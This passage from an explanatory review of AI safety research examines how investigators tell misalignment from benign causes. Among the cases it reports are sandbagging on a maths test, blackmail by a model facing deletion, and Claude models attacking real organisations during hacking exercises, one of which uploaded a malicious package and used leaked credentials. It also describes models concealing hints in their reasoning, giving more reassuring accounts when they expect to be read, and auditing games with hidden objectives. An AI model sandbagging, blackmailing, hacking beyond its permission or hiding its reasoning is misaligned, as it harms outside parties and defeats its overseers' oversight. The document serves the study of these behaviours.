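Changing one factor at a time can hide a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same behavior. If a model discloses a problem whenever it sees either a legal or an ethical reason, removing just one will make no difference, and an investigator may wrongly conclude that neither matters. The randomNum error, by contrast, occurred only when both misleading parameter names were present.

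The country was a hidden cause of this kind. Moving the client to Sweden lowered disclosure by only 6 percentage points in the original files, which could have been chance. After the researchers removed several other reasons to disclose, including a suggestion that the company was misleading investors, the same edit lowered disclosure from 19% to 3%. It reduced the odds of disclosure by a factor of about 1.3 in the original files and nearly 8 after the removals, so the difference isn't just an effect of working with low percentages.

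The label "ethical" is also imprecise. According to another model that graded Kimi's reasoning, a belief that the operations were illegal contributed to disclosure in 46% of the original runs. Tracking vehicles is less likely to seem illegal than tracking a persecuted minority, so changing the target to vehicles probably weakened the legal reason as well as the ethical one.

How often Kimi disclosed the surveillance also depended on the recipient. It did so in 88% of runs when the recipient was the company's board, but in 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for the company's landlords. Singh and colleagues infer that Kimi was mainly protecting people with money at stake. The rate for the landlords may have been low because the surveillance seemed irrelevant to them, but that can't easily explain the low rate for the regulator, who could have acted on the information.

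### When "the model was confused" goes too far

Investigators can also be too quick to accept an innocent explanation. Singh and colleagues gave R1 and OpenAI's o3 a math test, along with a file that said a model scoring above 50% would lose its math knowledge and not be deployed. R1 sandbagged, or deliberately did badly, in 60.5% of runs, and o3 in 31.6%. R1's reasoning suggested confusion about what the user wanted, since the prompt said the test was to see whether the model could be deployed, while the file said a high score would prevent deployment.

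The researchers made edits meant to clear up the confusion without telling the models to do well. One edit moved the warning into a change log, with a note that developers had removed it so that models wouldn't see it. Combining edits reduced sandbagging to 4.2% in R1 and 0% in o3, and the researchers concluded that confusion explained nearly all of the sandbagging in both models.

A researcher from an earlier study of o3 objected in the comments. In that study, o3 lowered its score when a high score threatened its deployment or knowledge, but not when the consequence was a spreadsheet update or a loss of points. One of the post's authors replied that only the deployment threat conflicted with the prompt's opening sentence, so only that threat could cause confusion. The researcher then shared results from prompts without that sentence. The threat still lowered o3's accuracy by about 10 percentage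 points in two of them, while the harmless consequences had no significant effect.

The author accepted that these results answered his point, and said the conclusion about o3 had been an oversight that could mislead readers. The results support the objector's claim, which was only that confusion couldn't explain everything o3 did. They don't show that confusion played no part.

He also argued that researchers can almost always find an edit that makes a bad behavior disappear. The author replied that he had designed the edits for R1 and then applied them to o3 without searching for ones that worked. That answers the objection about searching well, but it doesn't show that the edits changed only the confusion. As with the shutdown experiments, an instruction or hint can override a motive without revealing what it was.

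Tests of blackmail raise the same problem. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1, facing deletion, blackmailed people in 86% of runs. One line of the prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that line reduced blackmail to 18%.

The line was clearly a strong trigger, so the 86% is a poor guide to how often the model would blackmail someone without a line like it. But the result is weak evidence against self-preservation as the motive. A model with that motive should also blackmail more often when a prompt draws attention to its own future, and something still produced blackmail in 18% of runs. The essay also cites work by Macar and colleagues, who found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on blackmail.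 That is more direct evidence against the motive, provided the motive would appear in the written reasoning.

### How common are benign explanations?

The same essay lists ten alarming behaviors that turned out to have benign explanations, including shutdown resistance and Claude's refusals of safety research. It says that deeper investigation has largely led to benign explanations. The list shows that alarming behavior can have an innocent cause, but not how often it does, because the cases were chosen to illustrate that possibility.

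Some of the verdicts are also disputable. In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would improve another model's general math ability, but it often copied in answers to the practice problems instead. It stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The essay attributes the copying to poor judgment, but a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if it had to report on itself. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions to finish tasks. The essay counts excessive zeal as a benign explanation, but Anthropic has since described the model's recklessness as a form of misalignment.

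To estimate how common benign explanations are, researchers would need to randomly sample the incidents a company's monitors flag, investigate every sampled incident by rules fixed in advance, and report the results, including cases they couldn't decide. Even if 30 sampled incidents all proved benign, the true share caused by misalignment could still be nearly 10%.

### Twelve factors in eleven settings

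Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) used statistics instead of case studies in *Propensity Inference*. They built 11 settings in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. They then varied 12 factors at random and collected 628,653 replies from 23 models.

Six of the factors were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a model pursuing its own ends. These included a conflict between its goals and people's, a threat to replace it, and whether the bad act would work. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler text, and instructions to avoid misaligned behavior. The researchers estimated each factor's effect with this formula:

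odds of the bad act = e^(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b sets the starting rate for a given model and setting, and each c is the contribution of one factor, so every factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. To compare the two groups, they measured how much the formula's fit to the data improved with only the strategic factors (S), only the others (N), and all twelve (T):

strategic share = (S − N + T) / 2T

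If the improvements were 30, 20 and 50, the strategic share would be 60 / 100, or 60%. The actual share was slightly over half on average, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data.

*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, UK AISI's summary of the study, says the results support the view that earlier alarming cases partly reflected genuine misalignment, though it acknowledges that a different choice of factors could have produced a different split. The paper itself is more cautious. It avoids calling the behavior misaligned and says the work gives no direct evidence on such deeper questions.

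The paper's caution is justified, because a strategic factor can change behavior for an innocent reason. In one setting, the user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost never failed to send it unless their goals conflicted with people's. When they failed, they had often stopped to ask the user for clarification, which is a reasonable response to a conflict. Whether the bad act would achieve anything had only a small effect, which is some evidence that the models don't calculate consequences. But the researchers made this factor less obvious in the text than the threats and conflicts.

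The study's main advantage over individual cases is that it guards against circular analysis. The models almost never misbehaved at first, so the researchers revised the settings until they did. Suppose an investigator revises a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees the behavior decline. Almost any edit might have had that effect, because the investigator had tuned everything else to that exact version. To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues tried their revisions on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

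The Myanmar case shows a weakness in the formula, which gives each factor the same effect whatever the others are. It would average the country's small effect in the original files with its large effect in the edited files. Because the researchers varied the factors independently, they could use their data to look for factors that change each other's effects.

### Systematic and random errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goals or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal, which they call being a "hot mess". They divide the errors of reasoning models into a systematic part (bias) and a random part (variance).

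The simplest version of this division applies to an act that a model should never commit but does commit with probability p:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

If each error counts as 1 and anything else as 0, a model with error rate p has an average squared error of p, of which p² comes from bias and p(1 − p) from variance. Kimi K2 Thinking used workarounds 13% of the time, so bias contributes 0.017 and variance 0.113, which makes 87% of its error random. Gemma made the randomNum error 87% of the time, so 87% of its error is systematic. A mostly systematic error doesn't seem to be a sign of motive here, because Gemma apparently made an innocent mistake, while Kimi's workarounds seem to have had a motive.

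Dividing errors by how consistent they are doesn't show whether the model knew better. The division is more useful when applied across many tasks, because a model with a lasting bad goal should tend to make errors that serve that goal. A rare act could still be deliberate, especially if the model waits for a suitable opportunity.

### Does the model know it is a test?

All of these experiments are vulnerable to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognizes a test, but *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites a study by Lindner and colleagues in which Gemini models recognized which bad action a test was meant to detect and deliberately chose it.

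Singh and colleagues distinguish noticing that a situation is artificial from knowing what it is meant to measure, because a model needs the second to know which behavior to fake. In the investor experiment, Kimi K2.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it disclosed the surveillance about as often in those runs as in the rest. This suggests that mentioning a test made little difference to disclosure, but a model may recognize a test without saying so in writing. Anthropic likewise cautions that selecting transcripts without such remarks is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

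### When Claude entered real systems

In 2026, Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during hacking exercises. Each model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Some of them kept insisting that the real internet was a simulation.

In July, Anthropic described three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. The company now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning, which favored whatever let the model continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to pursue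 the task even when this could do harm.

#### Claude Mythos 5

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python software. To register, it looked for a phone number and tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for one, then found a disposable email service that worked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to enter a security company's database.

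Anthropic showed the results of the model's commands, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the original model had clearly said so in only 1% of its steps during the incident. Part of this gap is reasonable, since the original model had read in its prompt that it had no internet access. But that statement should have counted for less as contrary evidence accumulated. Suppose the prompt made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each result was four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Five independent results would make the odds about even, and ten would make the real internet about 1,000 times as likely. The actual results weren't independent, because a good enough replica would produce them all, but a replica of the whole internet is improbable.

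Anthropic also replayed the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, and changed the evidence available to it. The results should differ depending on which explanation is correct.

| Explanation | With stronger signs of the real internet | When told plainly that the system is real |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Attacks less often | Stops |
| Knows the target is real and doesn't care | Continues | Continues |
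| Reckless, with a convenient belief | Continues | Stops |
| Observed | Continued about as often | Abandoned the original upload route |

Mythos 5 said the target might be real in about 11% of replays, and in 88% when the signs that it was real were stronger, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. When told in a line of output that the system was live and not a replica, it never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

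This is good evidence against a simple mistake, because a model that cared about real harm but was misinformed should have become more careful as the evidence improved. It also counts against complete indifference. Other replays suggest that the model tended to continue what it was already doing. A reminder to attack only the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came right before the next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

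When Anthropic paused the transcript shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to the upload and asked about real-world effects, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that there could be some. Few did when the pause came later in the run. The question itself may have prompted the thought, so these answers don't prove that the original model had considered the risk. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that nobody would read them, compared with 13% otherwise, which suggests that it gave a more reassuring account when it expected its operators to read it.

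#### The other models

An unreleased research model spent much longer testing whether its surroundings were real, but reached the wrong conclusion. It stopped once it recognized a real company's name, but that may have been luck, since it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays from that point. When Anthropic gave it a way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its original target. This result is hard to reconcile with a wish to attack outsiders and suggests that pressure to finish the task mattered.

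Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognized that its target was a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Adding a record showing that the company was real barely changed how often the model accessed the site. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced access from 69% to 23% of replays, and what remained was mostly reading pages. A direct prohibition stopped it entirely. The model therefore responded to evidence about permission, but it rarely checked whether it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had authorized the attack, it always acknowledged that nobody had.

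In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the testing software kept the session going, and it eventually broke into someone else's machine. Anthropic has examined this case less closely and considers it the least worrying, largely because the model tried to give up.

#### The verdict

Anthropic concludes that the models' behavior was misaligned but stayed within their assigned tasks, with no sign that they had goals of their own or tried to hide evidence. Opus 4.7 comes closest to an honest mistake, though a careless one. Mythos 5 fits neither half of the usual definition, because it probably understood some of the possible harm, but there is no evidence that it was certain it was attacking real systems. Recklessness falls between mistake and misalignment, so researchers who must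 choose one label will disagree about cases like this even when they agree on the facts.

The company was judging its own models, though its second verdict was harsher than its first. It has agreed to give METR, an outside evaluator, access to investigate independently.

Evaluation awareness again makes it hard to test whether newer models would do the same. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had concluded, correctly this time, that the situation was at least partly fake. The lower rates are encouraging, but the tests can't show what these models would do if they reached the same conclusion about a real system.

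Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its training. The company had left out some exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. A version trained from the same midpoint with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The exercises therefore help, but this comparison doesn't establish where the biased reasoning came from.

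## Do self-reports and tools that look inside find the true cause?

Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of the hacking incidents because the explanation relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Many other investigations also use a model's written reasoning, or tools that read its activations. To test these methods, researchers need cases where they already know the cause of a behavior, or can measure it, so they can check whether the method finds it.

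### Do models admit to using a hint?

Researchers usually test a chain of thought by planting the cause themselves. They take a question that a model normally answers correctly and add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought, meaning one that includes what actually influenced the answer, should mention it. *CRoS* (2026) scores the test this way:

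admission rate = switches where the reasoning credits the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

If a hint changes 40 out of 100 answers and the reasoning cites the hint as a cause in 10 of those 40, the disclosure rate is 25%. The other 60 answers don't count because the hint didn't change them.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that planted cues changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Hints were still usually missing from the reasoning of later models, even though these were trained to reason at length before answering, which might have made their reasoning more faithful. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this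 less than 2% of the time.

Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open models. Admission rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Rates also vary with the kind of hint. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

These rates are inexact. Judging by the number of runs, Young asked each question once without a hint and once with each hint, at temperature zero. A model can still give different replies to the same prompt at that setting, so some answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the hint. In those cases, a chain of thought that left out the hint would have been accurate. The rates also depend on the grading method, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 switches gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage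 points apart.

The result also depends on whether researchers read the model's reasoning or its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 88% of cases, but the final answer did so in only 33%. But the study searched for keywords, so it would also have counted reasoning that mentioned the hint only to reject it.

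### Hints that take work to follow

A model can copy a planted answer without writing anything about it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that this should be much harder when the answer takes several steps to decode, because the model then has to write the steps down. They tested the idea only on Gemini models. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) extended the test to eleven models from six families, using difficult science questions that each model could already answer.

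In the simple version, the wrong answer appeared in a block of data next to the question. In the complex version, the model had to work it out from an expression such as (D × V + X) mod 4, the remainder when D × V + X is divided by 4. Each letter stands for a number, starting with A as 0 and B as 1, so D, V and X are 3, 21 and 23. The total is 86, the remainder is 2 and the planted answer is C.

All eleven models chose the hinted answer more often with the simple hint than without it. Dhoot and colleagues measured concealment by taking the rate at which a model followed the hint without acknowledging it and subtracting the rate at which it chose the same answer without the hint. The result ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex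 hints, but almost always wrote out the calculation.

This is encouraging for anyone who monitors chains of thought for harmful plans that take work to carry out. But the experiment can't show whether the models were unable to decode the hints silently or were less likely to follow a hint once they had to reason about it openly. Dhoot and colleagues also found that models usually wrote out the calculation even when they didn't need to. Some of this openness therefore seems to be a habit that further training could remove.

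They traced the habit through the training of OLMo 3, using the simple hint. After training on sample conversations, the model followed the hint in 19% of replies and concealed it in 43% of those. It often described giving in. In one reply, for example, it calculated C but chose B, "but I'm not sure why". After preference training, it followed the hint in 15% of replies but concealed it in 57% of those, and it tended to come up with new reasoning that led to the planted answer. Reinforcement learning then reduced how often it followed the hint to 10% of replies, but the rate of concealment changed little. Other models may develop differently.

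### Accounts that don't match the computation

Planted hints test whether a model reports an outside influence, but a model can also be wrong about its own method. In 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two computations running in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out only its last digit. If the estimate is from 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens.

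Claude could have learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, and learned to add by predicting correct sums. Pretraining doesn't require the explanation to match the method, so a mismatch doesn't mean Claude was hiding anything. A model's account of how it computed something is therefore weak evidence about the computation, even when the answer is right and the account is sensible.

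Self-reports can also be wrong about ordinary choices. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies, about as often as if it were choosing two shows at random.

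### Auditing games

Tools that read activations don't depend on what a model writes about itself. Researchers often test them with auditing games, in which investigators look for a hidden behavior that others deliberately trained into a model.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models used to train it, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it. Greater access can therefore be enough to find a hidden objective, but the result doesn't show which kind of access mattered. The training data included documents about the behavior, so searching the data could reveal a lot without studying activations.

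People can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 14 hidden behaviors into Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and skepticism toward AI regulation. They taught each behavior in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

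The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each audit. An audit succeeded if at least one guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
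| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. The five that do raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. For models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Across all the models, the average gains and losses roughly cancel out.

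That average includes honesty steering, which did badly, but some tools that look inside did succeed in some cases. When auditing one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone. It found it in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits activations into many separate features, and in 14 with an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations in words. But it found it in 15 with each of two tools that use a helper model and don't look inside.

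In another case, the model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone, and none of the tools that use activations helped. It found the behavior in at least 14 of 16 audits when it had a helper and could have the model write the user's messages. In those messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

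A tool can find good evidence that the agent fails to use. One model was trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. Honesty steering sometimes made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

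### Are planted behaviors too easy to find?

Researchers know the origin of a behavior they planted, but planting it may leave traces in the model that ordinary training doesn't. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that researchers had trained further on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes or bad medical advice.

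The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. They subtracted one set of activations from the other, averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens, and translated the averages into words. For a model trained on the false baking facts, the words included "Culinary". For a model that had acquired a love of cats through subliminal learning, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although it had trained only on numbers.

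An AI agent that received these results and could send five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 prompts but without the results did so for 39%. For details, the first agent got a high grade on 30% of the models and the second on 1%.

The likely reason is that every training example concerned the same subject, so a model could predict the text better with a constant bias toward that subject, whatever it was reading. To test this, Minder and colleagues removed the bias from the activations. The models became worse at predicting the narrow training text, and two of the three tested became better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one unrelated document for every ten narrow ones greatly weakened the traces, though some models then learned the intended facts less well. Ordinary chat training left almost no such traces.

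This is a serious objection to using auditing games as evidence that a tool will work on naturally occurring behavior. The AuditBench results are consistent with it. Tools that use activations helped most with models trained on documents about a single behavior, and helped little with models trained on example conversations, half of which were ordinary chats. But tools that don't use activations also did best on the models trained on documents, so those models may be easier to investigate by any method.

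### Testing explanations of natural behavior

CHIVE, the pipeline that investigated the randomNum error, makes it possible to test the same kinds of tools on behavior that nobody planted. It has four steps:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, with 30 replies to each.
2. An investigator model reads the replies and flags unexpected behaviors that occur in at least 30% of them. It also writes the fixed yes-or-no question used for counting.
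3. The investigator edits the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 different ways, and measures how often the behavior occurs after each edit.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers keep only those with high scores.

Karvonen and colleagues turn these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The researchers exclude changes in between, edits that changed several things at once, and edits whose results weren't reproduced on a second run.

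The gap between 15 and 50 points reduces mislabeling. With 30 replies per version, the standard error of a measured change can reach 13 points, so an edit that appeared to change the rate by 30 points could easily belong on either side of the gap. For randomNum, renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so a claim that the parameter names caused the error counts as true. The request to find bugs changed the rate by 44 points, so a claim that the request caused the error would count as neither true nor false.

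The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimate the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five requests to a tool that read the target model's activations. They tried an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder, which is trained to describe activations in ordinary sentences. They repeated the test with models from two other companies in Claude's place.

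The scores below give the chance that a predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5. The target model was Gemma-3-27B, and the test used 1,294 claims.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
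| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's score considerably worse. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings.

#### Why didn't the tools help?

The natural-language autoencoder almost never described a cause. Karvonen and colleagues examined its output for 479 claims for which editing the feature changed the behavior. They found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behavior for only 3 of them (0.6%). The output usually mentioned both the feature and the behavior, but a reader could already see those in the transcript.

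Weaker clues were more common. The output contained some support for the proposed cause in 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. By Bayes' rule, finding such a clue should multiply the odds that a claim is true by 47 / 30, or about 1.6. But most of that information was also in the transcript, and adding the clues to the transcript-only predictions improved the score by just 0.001.

The tools did change individual predictions, sometimes for the worse. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference. With only the transcript, the predictor had leaned toward the right answer.

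#### Would harder cases be different?

Anthropic uses similar tools when it examines new models before release, often to judge what a model believed or whether it knew it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons, in their post about the study, why the negative result might not apply to these examinations.

Most of the behaviors in CHIVE are fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have a clearer representation for a tool to find. Investigators studying a model before its release can also concentrate on unusually specific or surprising output, while this study measured average usefulness. A claim about what a model believed also differs from a prediction about an edited prompt.

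A tool's description of a model's internal state can imply a claim about cause. Suppose a tool suggests that a model represented a way around its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring mainly because it implies that the model would have behaved differently if it had represented the method as forbidden. The researchers conclude that such causal claims are only suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also recommend reporting separately what a careful reader could have learned from the transcript alone.

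The study covers only tools that read activations. It excluded methods that change activations, because changing them comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess. The negative result therefore has little bearing on experiments such as those on rhymes and refusals, in which researchers altered the activations and measured the effect. Activations may also lack the missing causal information, in which case researchers would have to examine the weights.

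Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses to test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defense on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. They described each behavior, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, each model included the published cause in its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This suggests that the tool wasn't needed to think of those causes. But there were only four cases, and the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

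### Training models to predict their own behavior

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on about 37,000 and 40,000 claims about their own behavior. For each claim, the model was shown one of its own conversations and predicted whether a particular edit would change what it had done.

Both models became much better at predicting the results of new experiments, and came close to Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. The improvement carried over to planted hints, which were not part of the training. In one test, users gave their opinion about a personal dispute, and the model had to say whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, the smaller model always answered yes. Afterward, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model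 always answered no before training, and afterward it still answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict.

A model could get better at predicting its own behavior by gaining access to its internal state or by learning general facts about how it behaves. To tell which was happening, the researchers trained a Llama model on the same data about Qwen, and Qwen on the data about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behavior as accurately as the other model predicted itself. So the improvement doesn't seem to require anything like introspection. However, an earlier study with the same two models found an advantage for self-prediction when the cause was a planted hint.

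Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the results of experiments but misled stronger ones, because the trained models confidently described specific experiments and often gave the wrong results for them.

### Reading first, then intervening

Researchers can use activations to find candidate causes and then test the candidates by changing them. The difficulty is that a sparse autoencoder may have two million features, far too many to test one at a time. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how OpenAI narrows them down. Each feature gets a score for its estimated contribution to a particular reply:

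attribution ≈ (activity above the feature's average) × (rise in the reply's log probability per unit of activity)

Suppose one feature is 3 units above its average and each unit raises the log probability of the model's reply by 0.2, so its score is 0.6. Another feature would raise the log probability by 0.5 per unit but is at its average level, so its score is zero. Researchers could use the second feature to push the model toward that reply, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote the reply on its own. The score is an approximation because it is calculated as if every unit had the same effect.

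The OpenAI researchers scored features on pairs of good and bad replies to the same prompt, and picked the 100 whose scores differed most between the good and bad replies. They then strengthened or suppressed each feature and had another model grade the new replies. They did this for two models. One had learned to misbehave broadly after training on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The researchers also tested features whose activity differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. In both cases, fewer of those features changed the behavior.

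The same feature ranked highest in both cases. It is most active on heated political writing, and strengthening it in well-behaved models increased misaligned replies by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. The result shows that the feature can cause both problems, which reading activations alone could not show. It is weaker evidence that the feature was the main cause in the original models. Strengthening it produced aggressive, often violent language, which a grader would probably mark as misaligned even if the original bad replies were calm and merely wrong. Suppressing the feature in the misbehaving models is a better test of its role there.

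### Several explanations can fit the same network

Even a complete set of such experiments may not identify a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough to examine exhaustively. It had two inputs, A and B, and two hidden layers of three units each, and it learned to output 1 when exactly one input was 1. This function is called XOR, and there are several ways to compute it. For example:

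- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both give the right output for all four possible inputs, so you can't tell from the output which one the network uses. But only the first computes, as an intermediate step, whether both inputs are 1, so looking inside the network might settle the question.

Méloux and colleagues tried two common approaches. They first looked for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, and found 85. Each part had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of what its units were computing, which made more than 45,000 explanations in total. They then started from two candidate methods of computing XOR and searched for units that matched the intermediate steps. A match counted only if replacing the units' activations changed the output exactly as the method predicted. They found perfect matches for both methods, 159 in total.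 An intervention can therefore confirm an explanation without excluding its rivals.

Larger networks generally had more explanations, and choosing the simplest did not leave just one. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, at least up to four functions. This offers some hope for language models, which learn many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models and that the problem might not carry over, but they argue that anyone who expects it to disappear should show why.

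Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If two explanations give the same predictions for every prompt and intervention an investigator cares about, she can use either to predict or control the model. If she wants to know how the model will behave in a new situation, they may give different predictions, which she can test. Researchers can test an explanation of a language model on far more inputs than the XOR network's four, so a wrong explanation has more chances to fail, provided that they use prompts other than the ones that suggested it.
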